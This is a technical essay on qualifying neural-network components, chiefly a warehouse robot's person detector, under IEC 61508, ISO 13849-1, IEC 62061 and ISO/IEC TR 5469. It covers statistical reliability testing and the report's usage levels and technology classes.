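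*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) questions a closely related distinction in TR 5469, between a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, for example to make a prediction. An adaptive controller does not fit this description, because it sends commands to actuators. In the 1990s, for example, NASA flew an MD-11 airliner in which a neural network translated the pilots' ordinary steering inputs into engine thrust and continued to adapt during the flight. The distinction is easier to apply to a person detector with fixed parameters, because its runtime code and parameters are separate files.

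### Techniques that fail

Stateless design is the only technique that ISO/IEC rejects outright, calling it "not appropriate" for AI. Stateless software keeps little or no memory of earlier inputs, which makes it easier to test. ISO/IEC gives no reason for the rejection, and it is hard to see one for a person detector that examines each image separately and keeps no memory of earlier images. The rejection makes more sense for networks that carry information from one image to the next or keep learning in service.

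Formal proof fails mainly because neural networks are too large. ISO/IEC considers it possible for portions of an AI application but hardly possible for the whole. The lack of a specification is another obstacle. An engineer might be able to prove that a detector's output always stays between 0 and 1, but the detector could still give a worker a score of 0.02 and miss them.

### Full test coverage of a tiny network

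Structure-based testing, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, is the least obvious case because a network can achieve full coverage. Branch coverage requires the tests to take every branch in every direction. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest of the four measures, also requires them to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

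Take a network with just two neurons that decides whether the robot should brake. Its inputs are the distance *d* to the nearest person in metres and the robot's speed *v* in metres per second:

*h*₁ = max(0, 0.8*v* − *d*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *v* − 1.1)

The robot brakes if *h*₁ − *w* × *h*₂ is greater than 0, where *w* is a parameter set by training. With *w* = 0, it brakes as soon as a person is closer than 0.8*v*. At full speed this distance is 1.2 m, the length of the protective field, and at lower speeds the robot also has enough room to stop. Now suppose training has produced *w* = 5 instead.

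| Speed and distance | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | With *w* = 0 | With *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s, 0.6 m | 0.2 | 0 | brakes | brakes |
| 1.5 m/s, 2.0 m | 0 | 0.4 | drives on | drives on |
| 1.5 m/s, 1.1 m | 0.1 | 0.4 | brakes | drives on |

The program has three branches, one for each maximum and one for the final decision. The first two tests take all three in both directions, so branch coverage is 100%. Each decision contains only one condition, so MC/DC is also 100%. Both networks pass both tests. But with *w* = 5, the robot at full speed drives into a person it could have stopped for, as the third row shows. At that speed it does not brake for a person at any distance.

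In an ordinary program, someone would have had to write a line that switches off the brakes at high speed, and a reviewer would have asked which requirement it came from. The two networks run the same code and differ in only one number. A careful reader can still notice the problem with two neurons. A hundred such neurons, however, can be on or off in up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, each with its own formula for the output, but branch coverage only requires each neuron to have been on once and off once. Many networks don't have even these branches to test, since ISO/IEC notes that deep networks typically contain no branching statements.

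### The entry on artificial intelligence

IEC 61508-3 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of techniques for software architecture. In IEC's draft, the technique has no recommendation at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, gives the same grades for the 2010 edition, and Becker and colleagues confirm the SIL 1 grade.

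The row covers only a narrow part of AI. IEC describes systems that forecast faults from trends, correct them, and support maintenance and supervision while the equipment is running. It cites a 1986 paper on exception handling and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that apply written rules. IEC calls such systems very efficient because their rules could come straight from the specification and people could check them against it.

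For the warehouse robot, fault correction might mean a program that detects an implausible scanner reading, say four metres when all the neighbouring readings are one metre, and replaces it with an estimate. IEC refers here to a warning that error-correcting codes can properly correct only a certain share of errors, so a safety system should normally discard faulty data. It is safer for the robot to stop than to rely on the estimate. The person detector does not correct faults in this sense, so the row does not apply to it.

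Many engineers nevertheless read the row as covering all AI. Analog Devices summarises it as advice against using AI at any level above SIL 1. M. A. Lundteigen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology goes further, writing in a course text on IEC 61508 that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. That claim is too strong even for fault correction, because developers can use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it to the assessor.

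Lundteigen's other reasons are better. They come from a separate annex, which lists properties safety software should have, including a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. All four are difficult to achieve with a deep network. The broad reading is therefore wrong about the text but close to right in practice. Ladkin considers software based on symbolic AI, which includes expert systems, mostly suitable for standard verification, unlike software based on machine learning. So the only explicit warning about AI in these tables concerns a kind that is easier to check than a neural network.

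### The software clauses of ISO 13849-1

ISO 13849-1 distinguishes between embedded software, which a manufacturer builds into a component such as a scanner, and application software, which a machine builder writes for a particular machine. It also distinguishes between limited variability languages, such as ladder diagrams and function block diagrams, in which programmers mostly connect ready-made blocks, and full variability languages, such as C, in which they can write almost anything.

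ISO 13849-1 has fewer requirements for software when the programmer has less freedom. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview by Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a shortened procedure in the current edition for application programs that connect validated blocks on verified hardware. It lets programmers go directly from the specification to the code. A machine builder could put the person detector into such a block and connect it to the stop in a few minutes, but somebody would first have to validate the block, which is the difficult part.

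DGUV reports that the introduction to the software section states that the section contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI. This does not ban neural networks, but it does not provide a way to qualify one either. Designers still have to meet the general requirements, which include a step-by-step development process with reviews and tests at each stage.

The clause on parameters, which covers settings such as the length of a protective field, does not seem to cover the parameters a network learns in training. DGUV explains that the clause applies only to parameters that authorised people set manually with software, not to automated parameterisation. The detector also cannot count as a well-tried component for category 1, because the standard now rules this out for complex components.

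A new annex in the standard grades the software measures by performance level. It lets designers use the measures for the next lower level for software in the test channel of category 2, or in diverse channels of category 3 or 4. If the person detector were one of two diverse channels in a level d stop, its software might only have to follow the measures for level c. But these measures are still written for software that people have specified and can check.

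Designers have to use IEC 61508 for the hardest cases. The 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 required embedded software for performance level e to follow IEC 61508-3 at SIL 3. The current edition refers designers to IEC 61508 for functions that have to act less than once a year. Designers could also add the person detector to the protective stop as a finished subsystem developed under IEC 61508, but it would first have to meet IEC 61508-3.

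### The software levels of IEC 62061

A designer using IEC 62061 has to turn to IEC 61508-3 sooner, because IEC 62061 excludes the design of complex programmable electronics. It divides the remaining software into three levels. Level 1 covers programs in a limited variability language on a controller that already meets a functional safety standard, and level 2 covers programs in a full variability language on such a controller. At level 3, the designer has to apply IEC 61508-3. A camera system with its own neural network is complex programmable electronics by any reasonable reading, so its developer would need IEC 61508 from the start.

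The 2026 amendment has not changed this. IEC (2025) put a four-page final draft to a vote between 5 December 2025 and 16 January 2026, and four pages is hardly enough to set out a method for qualifying neural networks. The consolidated edition that IEC (2026) published on 20 March keeps the exclusion, and the summary of its scope and main changes does not mention machine learning.

### Why better hardware does not help

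More or better hardware does not compensate for mistakes in the software. Suppose a detector misses people who crouch at low shelves because its training images contained nobody crouching. The manufacturer installs two cameras and two computers, both running the same network. This is the usual structure for category 3, and it works well against a broken camera, but when both cameras show a crouching worker, both copies make the same mistake. Two networks that each missed one person in 1,000 independently would both miss only one in a million, whereas two identical copies given practically the same scene both miss about one in 1,000.

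Two differently trained networks may do better if they make different mistakes. If neither training set contains images of crouching people, both networks may well overlook them. ISO/IEC therefore advises developers to consider diversity in the training data as well as in the software.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a system's automatic tests detect:

DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

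Here λ_DD is the rate of detected dangerous failures and λ_DU the rate of undetected ones. DGUV gives a minimum of 60% for each part of a category 2 channel and a figure of 99% for category 4. The detector could reach 99% with memory tests, comparisons between the two computers and a checksum. The checksum is a number calculated from all the stored parameters, and it changes if one of them does. These tests detect when the hardware departs from what the developers released. They do not detect bad training, because if the developers released a badly trained network, the checksum is still correct and the two computers still agree. The formula also leaves out training errors, because both rates count only random hardware failures.

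The calculated failure rate has the same gap, which can be large. Suppose the detector's computer has 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and people step into the robot's path six times an hour. If the network misses one person in 10,000, these misses alone make the stop fail 6 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. That is 600 times the upper limit for performance level d. It is also 12,000 times the computer's failure rate, so eliminating the computer's failures would reduce the total by less than 0.01%.

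## How much testing a failure-rate claim would need

A manufacturer who lacks the usual development evidence could instead test the finished person detector and measure how often it fails. The detector's failures are systematic, but the images that cause them turn up unpredictably, so a failure rate can describe how often they occur in a given warehouse. Modest claims need a feasible amount of testing, but demonstrating the failure rates required for many machine safety functions would take centuries of operation on a single machine. The result would also apply only to the network and surroundings tested.

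### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the detector fails dangerously at a constant rate λ. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without a failure is then exp(−λ*T*). If the true rate were *r* or worse, this probability would be at most exp(−*rT*). The tester chooses a small number *a*, the acceptable chance that such a bad detector passes the test, and keeps testing until exp(−*rT*) has fallen to *a*. This takes

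*T* = ln(1/*a*)/*r*

hours without a single failure. For 95% confidence, *a* is 0.05 and ln(1/*a*) is about 3.0. For 99% it is about 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the resulting hours for each power of ten. The last two columns show how long the 95% test would take on one robot and on a fleet of 400, all running round the clock.

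| Claimed PFH below | Hours at 95% | Hours at 99% | One robot | 400 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years | 1 month |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 years | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years | 9 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 years | 86 years |

The protective stop needs performance level d, which limits the whole safety path to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The safety controller, contactors and brakes use 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ of this, and the detector's computer uses another 5 × 10⁻⁸. That leaves 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the network's errors. Showing that the network stays within this limit would take about four million hours of testing.

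A test plan can allow for one failure, but the test then needs about 4.7/*r* hours instead of 3.0/*r*. Developers who see their detector miss a person will normally want to fix it, though, and the fixed version has no test hours yet. Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that 10,000 hours without a failure are much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures that have since been fixed.

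For functions that rarely have to act, testers count demands. A function that fails with probability *p* on each demand handles all of *n* independent demands correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so showing a failure probability below *p* with confidence 1 − *a* takes about ln(1/*a*)/*p* demands without a failure. At 95% confidence, that is about 300 demands for a PFDavg below 10⁻² and about 3,000 for one below 10⁻³. These numbers are manageable. For a neural network that watches a furnace flame and has to shut off the gas once every few years, a team could stage 300 flame failures in a few weeks.

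The number of demands also determines how reliable the robot's detector would have to be. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) uses a criterion from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people. The probability of a correct output must be greater than 1 − *L*/*D*, where *L* is the highest permitted PFH and *D* is the number of demands per hour. With *L* = 10⁻⁶ and six people an hour stepping into the robot's path, the detector may miss at most one person in six million. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 18 million encounters, which would take nearly six years on a test track where somebody steps out every ten seconds, day and night.

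### The two papers from 1993

Most of the later debate goes back to two papers from 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli looked at aircraft systems that must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. A system exactly at that limit runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Seeing one failure in testing would take over a million years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

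Butler and Finelli also checked whether developers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Their targets are thousands of times stricter than the one for the protective stop, so their conclusion does not automatically apply to industrial machines. They call failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour moderate reliability, and a large fleet can accumulate enough hours to demonstrate rates in part of that range.

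Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the ones that rarely cause failures. In tests of a command and control system, after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A person detector probably has similarly rare faults, such as failing to detect a worker who is carrying a mirror or kneeling behind a half-empty pallet.

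They also show that if engineers know nothing about the failure rate beforehand and the software then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). This is one half when *t* = *t*₀, so a fleet of 400 robots that has just completed its ten months without a failure has an even chance of at least one failure in the next ten months.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject the way people often cite their work for a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand. Faster computers have already moved the limit, because developers can now run very long tests on emulated machines. The main doubts are then about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer was right.

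A simulator can check a person detector's answers automatically, and a hundred computers each simulating one encounter per second would complete 18 million encounters in about two days. But if the simulated workers never kneel, even 18 million encounters won't measure how often the detector misses a kneeling worker.

### Retraining, drift and a new site

The formula is valid only if the test demands are representative and independent, the software stays the same, and somebody notices every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the software must not retain memory between demands, or must at least start each demand from a known state. A detector that examines every image separately meets this condition more easily than most ordinary programs. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a counter that works 65,535 times and then fails. A network with fixed parameters contains no such counter, although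 the software around it might.

Retraining breaks the assumption that the software stays unchanged. If developers retrain the detector every month, 400 robots collect only 292,000 hours with each version. Even with no failures, those hours support a claim of about 1.03 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which just misses SIL 1. To count hours from earlier versions because the new one is similar, the developers would need a separate reason to believe that it is no worse.

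Drift makes the test demands unrepresentative. Suppose the detector recognises almost everyone in light clothing but misses one in 1,000 people in dark hooded jackets. Nobody wears such a jacket during a summer test, but in January a tenth of the people who step in front of the robot do. The detector then misses one person in 10,000, which as before is 600 times too many for performance level d. A larger fleet makes this problem worse in one respect, because with 3,000 robots the manufacturer could finish three million hours in six weeks, all in the same season. Daniels and Tudor make a similar objection to counting a million copies running for one hour as a million hours of experience.

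A new site changes the demands all at once, since another warehouse may have reflective floors or workers who ride on trolleys. Daniels and Tudor mention the Ariane 5 rocket, where software that had worked on Ariane 4 failed catastrophically under slightly different flight conditions. It can also be hard to tell which differences matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

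The figure of three million test hours assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the detector misses a worker and the robot passes 40 cm away, the log shows an uneventful trip. If people notice only one miss in ten, the rate of noticed failures is a tenth of the true rate, and the test has to be ten times as long, or 30 million hours. A manufacturer can largely avoid this problem by letting the laser scanner control the stop and running the detector alongside it with no control over the robot. The software saves the images for a person to check whenever the scanner registers something and the detector does not. This is also a safe way to collect the hours, although it does not reveal people whom both devices miss.

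### Five missed frames in a row

Independence matters most when testers count camera frames. Suppose the detector processes ten frames a second and misses a person in 1% of them, and the robot can tolerate four misses in a row but not five. In five frames, or half a second, the robot travels 0.75 m at full speed. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in five given frames is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰.

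But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so if the network misses a crouching worker once, it will probably miss the same worker a tenth of a second later. In the worst case, it detects 99% of people in every frame and the remaining 1% in none. Its miss rate per frame is still 1%, but the probability of five misses in a row is now 10⁻², a hundred million times higher than if misses were independent. Between these extremes, if a miss is followed by another with probability *q*, five misses in a row have probability 0.01 × *q*⁴.

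| Probability that another miss follows | Five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50% | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 7 × 10⁻³ |
| 100% | 10⁻² |

With six encounters an hour and five critical frames in each, the first row gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, which is lower than any rate on the SIL scale. The last row gives one failure about every 17 hours. The detector's published accuracy would be 99% per frame in both cases.

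Testers can avoid the mistake by counting encounters, so that a million frames of 1,000 people count as 1,000 independent trials, not a million. If the detector passes all of them, the formula supports a claim that it fails in fewer than about three encounters in 1,000. This assumes that the 1,000 people vary as much as the people in the warehouse do. A thousand recordings of the same ten volunteers would be much weaker evidence.

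Butler and Finelli found the same trap in systems where three separately written programs vote on each output. If each program fails on one input in a million, independence gives a system failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ for an hour with one input per second. Without independence, it could be anything up to about 10⁻². Tests of a reasonable length cannot settle the matter, because they would have to be long enough to reveal the rare joint failures. (Redundant neural networks have this problem too.)

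### Operating experience in the standards

Under IEC 61508, an existing component can qualify as "proven in use" through a documented record of good service. Annex D of part 7 contains the statistics for software. It lists ten times as many hours for each SIL as the table above, such as 30 million for SIL 2 at 95% confidence, because it starts from the stricter end of each range. In the version that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, the SIL 1 row has fewer hours for 99% confidence than for 95%, which must be a misprint.

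According to Ladkin and Littlewood, assessors often meet developers who want to calculate a SIL by putting their operating hours into the formula. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, over three times the number needed to claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Because an operating system keeps a great deal in memory, a single trial has to include everything that happens from switching it on to switching it off. Hardly any such sequence occurs twice, so Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the client would have to show that exactly the recorded sequences will occur again.

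This seems stricter than the mathematics, which only requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as past ones, but even that is hard to show. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, considers the approach close to infeasible for operating systems, although the annex recommends it as particularly suitable for them.

Morikawa and Matsubara apply proven in use to learned components and rate it as one of the cheapest of five approaches, but its conditions are severe. The program file and the processor chip must stay exactly the same, the record must cover a long period, such as a year or more, and retraining is not allowed. A manufacturer who discovers that the detector overlooks crouching people must choose between keeping the record and fixing the detector. Even with a full year's record, the formula supports a claim of only about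 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour for one robot running without a failure.

Annex D has new wording, explanations and examples in the third edition (IEC, 2026, summary of part 7). According to IEC (2026), the new part 3 incorporates the requirements of a 2016 specification on proven-in-use software and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4. It also adds requirements for repeating tests after a change. Ladkin (2022), who worked on the new annex, reports in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* that nearly everyone considers Annex D insufficient but that experts disagree about what else it should contain.

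Experts disagree partly about whether software should have a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor think it should not, because the probability of failure changes with the software's memory and surroundings. They would prefer better evidence before the software enters service, but neural networks lack that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini reply that engineers are uncertain about any complex system and that probability is the natural way to express this uncertainty. Ladkin notes that IEC 61508 sets no numerical target for software. A good test result therefore does not automatically give the detector a systematic capability, even if the test was long enough.

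ISO/IEC TR 5469 is more open to statistics. Clause 10.2.5 describes many trained systems as deterministic but with inputs too complex to assess except statistically. Testers cannot obtain a hard upper limit on the error rate, but they can calculate a confidence interval for a given distribution of inputs. The main condition is that the test data is "sufficiently similar" to the data the system receives in operation, and the assessor is left to decide what counts as sufficient. Ladkin and Littlewood require an identical distribution, which no warehouse could achieve exactly because conditions there change from month to month.

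The clause also recommends including rare but dangerous events more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. Suppose one person in 100 is crouching. A random sample of 3,000 encounters contains about 30 crouching people, and even if the detector sees all of them, it could still miss almost 10% of crouching people. If the sample instead contains 1,500 crouching and 1,500 standing people and the detector sees them all, it could miss up to about 0.2% of each group, which is a much tighter limit for crouching people and a somewhat looser one for standing people. To estimate the overall miss rate in the warehouse, the tester has to weight the two groups by how common they are there.

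### Bayesian replies

None of these calculations include what engineers know before the test. Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible failure rate and update it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini used this approach in 1993 and found that it gives only limited help. If developers need an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, they practically have to believe it has that chance before testing starts.

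In 2011 they put more weight on a different kind of prior belief, that the software is perfect, meaning that it never fails. Careful development is better evidence for this than for a particular failure rate, because it aims to remove every fault. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a 2013 method that combines such evidence with operating history to obtain deliberately pessimistic predictions.

A simple version of the idea shows how much it can save. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the software is perfect. Assume the worst about the remaining cases, namely that its failure probability is just above the limit *p* that the manufacturer wants to claim, since a slightly faulty system is the hardest to catch. After *n* demands without failure, the probability that the software meets the limit is then at least

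π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

For a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands and 95% confidence, this gives the following numbers.

| Prior probability of perfection | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,100 |
| 50% | 2,900 |
| 90% | 750 |
| 95% | none |

The usual formula requires 3,000 tests, so the Bayesian method saves a lot of testing only if the engineers were already confident. For a safety controller program of a few dozen lines, which several people have checked against its specification, a 90% probability of perfection may be reasonable. For a network that recognises people in camera images, hardly anyone would put that probability much above zero, and at zero no number of tests is enough. Developers could replace perfection with a very low failure rate, such as one miss in 100 million. But they would need a reason to expect such a low rate before testing, which would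 normally have come from a conventional development process.

Conservative Bayesian methods are therefore more useful for the conventional parts of a safety system. Littlewood and Rushby's *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning* analyses systems with two different channels, either of which can bring about the safe state. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000 and a simple conventional channel has a 90% probability of being perfect. The stop can fail only if the detector misses the person and the other channel is imperfect. If the two estimates are independent, the probability that the stop fails on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

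## Classifying AI by its role and by how far it can be assured

The person detector lacks the development records that IEC 61508 calls for, and testing it enough to compensate usually takes too long. How much this matters depends on what a network does in the machine. A detector that triggers the protective stop can cause an injury by missing one person, whereas a network that predicts when the battery needs replacing can make frequent errors without hurting anyone. ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore classifies an AI component by usage level, which describes how directly it can affect a safety function, and by technology class, which describes how far developers can assure it with known methods.

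### Usage levels

The table below lists the six usage levels, with slightly shortened definitions from the Bureau of Indian Standards edition and an example of each from the warehouse.

| Level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-relevant electronic system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | The person detector that triggers the protective stop |
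| A2 | In a safety-relevant electronic system, where it cannot make the function's decisions automatically | A network that checks the brakes for wear |
| B1 | Only in the development of such a system; the function developed with it can decide automatically | A network that writes code for the safety controller |
| B2 | Only in the development of such a system; no automatic decision-making by the function is possible | A network that writes code for a brake-wear display |
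| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The planner |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour | A battery-life predictor on its own computer |

As an example of Level C, the Bureau of Indian Standards gives an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The level also includes AI that clearly reduces the risk further but could fail without making the risk unacceptable. The planner fits both descriptions because it determines how often the robot gets close to people, and it steers the robot around most of them.

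The examples for level D are a sandbox and a hypervisor, two kinds of software that confine a program to its own share of a computer. The battery predictor could run on the same chip as other software if a hypervisor kept it from using that software's memory and processing time.

### Technology classes

AI belongs to class I if developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. A PID controller with fitted gains is in class I, as is a small decision tree that an engineer has checked and corrected as a list of rules. Existing standards only partly cover class II AI, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III AI, existing standards are not enough, and no known additional methods achieve the necessary risk reduction.

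To classify a component, engineers follow a three-stage procedure in TR 5469, in which they choose the properties the component must have in its application, such as resistance to manipulated inputs, and look for methods that can achieve them. The class therefore depends on the task as well as the technology. A network that recognises a printed marker on a charging station may be class II even if a network of the same design that recognises people is class III.

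The class can also change over time. The Bureau of Indian Standards describes class III as lacking known methods "at the time of publication", which was 2024. If researchers found a good way to verify image networks, a person detector could move from class III to class II with its parameters unchanged.

A more serious difficulty is that TR 5469 has no test for telling classes II and III apart. The Bureau of Indian Standards considers deep learning models "more likely" to belong to one of these two than to class I, but does not say which. Suppose the detector's developers use varied training data, run a long test programme and add a second network trained on different images. They may consider this enough risk reduction and call the detector class II. An assessor who thinks that both networks will miss crouching people may call it class III. They would have to agree on whether the safety argument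 works before they could agree on a class.

### What each combination allows

TR 5469 combines the two scales in a table, which comes down to two rows:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements for each level | No sufficient methods known | Not possible |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards | Possible |

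The distinction between the five levels from A1 to C matters only for class II, where each level has its own set of requirements. A class III network has no known route to acceptance, whether it triggers the stop itself or only helps engineers develop the stop function. The Bureau of Indian Standards notes that the additional methods for class II are not equally effective in all applications and at all levels, so a method that is good enough for a brake check may not be good enough for the person detector.

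The class does not matter at level D because engineers only have to show that the network cannot affect the safety function, not that it works. They can do this by examining the conventional equipment around it. Learning in service is acceptable for the same reason. The battery predictor's outputs, for example, can change from day to day because none of them can reach the brakes.

At the other levels, developers have to finish training before the machine goes into service, even if the technology is simple. The Bureau of Indian Standards counts linear functions as AI models, so a motor controller that adjusted its own three gains while driving could break this rule if it affected the protective stop. Engineers have used self-tuning controllers for decades.

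### Several classes in one product

A single AI component usually contains elements of more than one class. The person detector's bottom layers are a processor or graphics chip, the machine code, and mathematical libraries such as CUDA. Its top layers are the network and the application graph, which determines how data flows between the camera, the network and the output.

Existing methods work for the libraries but not for what the detector has learned about people, which is stored in its parameters. The libraries can therefore be class I, while the trained network is class II or III.

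This makes a statement like "the detector's software is class I" easy to misread. It may be true of 99% of the lines of code and of every certified tool, but omit the only element that can mistake a worker for a pallet. TR 5469 sets no requirement on this point, but the Bureau of Indian Standards includes every element in the safety considerations, even those that existing methods cover. The protective stop needs all of these elements to work, so a single class III element prevents a safety claim for the whole detector.

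Usage levels can also vary within one machine. A warehouse robot could have a person detector at A1, a brake check at A2, a planner at C and a battery predictor at D, so it makes little sense to assign a single class or usage level to "the robot's AI".

### A learned diagnostic

Suppose the network in the brake check detects a worn spring from the sound of the brakes. Its level can change with its role. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives diagnostics inside a safety system as its example of A2, but notes that the evaluation can change depending on whether the diagnostic is critical to safety or one minor contribution among many.

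The failure calculation shows which it is. The protective stop's total of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour included 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the contactors and brakes. Suppose these parts develop dangerous faults at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the lower figure assumes that the network detects 90% of them and stops the robot before anybody steps in front of it. If the network detects only half, the contactors and brakes contribute 10⁻⁶ per hour. With the scanner and safety controller, the total is 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the stop no longer meets performance level d.

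The network is critical in this design, so calling it A2 because it only does diagnostics would understate its role. It also decides by itself when the robot must stop for a worn brake, which is hard to distinguish from the automatic decision-making of A1. The network is not allowed to keep adapting to the sound of each robot's brakes. If it adapted, it could slowly come to treat a worn spring as normal, but without adapting it may raise false alarms on a noisy robot.

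The manufacturer could instead include a conventional brake test at the start of each shift and base the risk calculation on that test alone. Technicians would then use the network only to decide which brakes to check first. If the network failed, the calculated risk would stay the same, so the network would fit the description of level C.

According to IEC's summary of the final draft of part 2, the third edition of IEC 61508 introduces requirements for diagnostic functions, and part 3 refers to part 2 for the software used in them. A learned brake check that counts towards the failure calculation would have to meet these requirements as well as any for AI.

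### An advisory display

Suppose that after a protective stop, a supervisor in a control room must confirm that the aisle is clear before the robot can move again. A neural network examines the camera images and displays "clear" or "person present". The supervisor presses the button to confirm, so the network makes no automatic decision.

This is level A2 if the supervisor's confirmation is part of a safety function that prevents the robot from restarting near a person. IEC notes in the 2025 draft of IEC 61508-1 that a human can be part of such a function, although the draft does not cover the human factors in detail.

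In practice, the distinction between A1 and A2 depends on whether the supervisor has the means and the time to check the display. A supervisor with a window overlooking the aisle can compare the display with their own view. One who has only the display, or must confirm 200 restarts a shift, will probably press the button whenever it shows "clear", so the network effectively makes the decision. The Bureau of Indian Standards treats the level of automation as a separate risk factor, which covers both the information an operator has about the system and their options for intervening. A designer who wants to classify the display as A2 would need to assess the control room as well as the software.

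### A network that writes safety code

A network that writes the safety controller's program never runs on the robot. Taken literally, the definition puts this network at level B1, because the finished program decides automatically when to stop. The network would be at B2 if it wrote only a display program that makes no automatic decisions. The number could also depend on whether the AI tool makes design decisions without an engineer. The wording for B2 does not make clear which function it refers to, so a developer and an assessor could assign different levels to the same tool.

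The classification seems too strict in this case. Large language models are hard to assure, so a tool based on one might well be class III, and TR 5469 lists no sufficient methods for class III at level B1. But the tool's output is ordinary code, which people can check without understanding the network. If the tool writes 40 lines that open both contactors when the scanner signals, a reviewer can compare each line with the requirements, and a tester can time the contactors exactly as if a person had written the program.

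Under TR 5469, parameters that an algorithm has found in data can be class I once engineers have analysed and verified them, even if the algorithm itself has not been assured. It would be consistent to treat AI-written code the same way. This argument depends on thorough checks, and it is weaker if the network also writes the requirements or the tests, because they could then contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

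The new edition of IEC 61508 covers such tools separately from AI, in a new annex to part 3 on off-line support tools. The 2025 draft of that annex covers topics including how a developer classifies a tool for a particular use and how much confidence a record of earlier use can provide. The draft of part 4 defines two ways of checking a tool's output. Direct verification does not depend on any other software tool, while indirect verification either depends on one or takes place after the output has become part of the system. A person who reads the 40 lines against the specification is verifying them directly. Asking a second AI model to review them would be indirect verification, and the developer would have to consider how far to trust that model too.

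### A planner that causes more stops

The planner is the most important of these cases because machine learning is usually used in machines as a learned controller outside the safety function. Suppose that after an update the planner takes shorter routes past the packing stations. The robot delivers more pallets, but people step into the protective field twice as often. The protective stop is unchanged, but it has more opportunities to fail and its brakes wear faster. How much this adds to the risk is a separate calculation.

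This is the example that the Bureau of Indian Standards gives for level C. The planner is also a large network that takes camera images, so it could well be class III. TR 5469 lists no sufficient methods for this combination. Taken literally, the table therefore has no place for a robot with a learned planner and a fully conventional protective stop, even if the stop would protect people from anything the planner might do.

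The manufacturer could try to bring the planner to level D, but a sandbox alone would not achieve this. It prevents the planner from overwriting the safety controller's memory, but the planner can still affect the protective stop by how it moves the robot. If it could command 2.5 m/s, the robot would need about 2.6 m to stop, more than twice the length of the protective field. The definition of level D therefore includes control of the AI's behaviour as well as segregation.

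TR 5469 does not settle whether any planner can have "no impact" on the stop. On a strict reading none can, since every route the planner chooses affects how often somebody steps into the field. On a more practical reading, the planner has no impact if the stop still meets its target under the worst conditions the planner can create. Engineers would then have to limit the robot's speed by conventional means and design the stop for the highest possible number of demands, but the planner could be any class and could even learn in service. Level D is of much use for controllers only on this second reading.

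### From an informative report to IEC 61508

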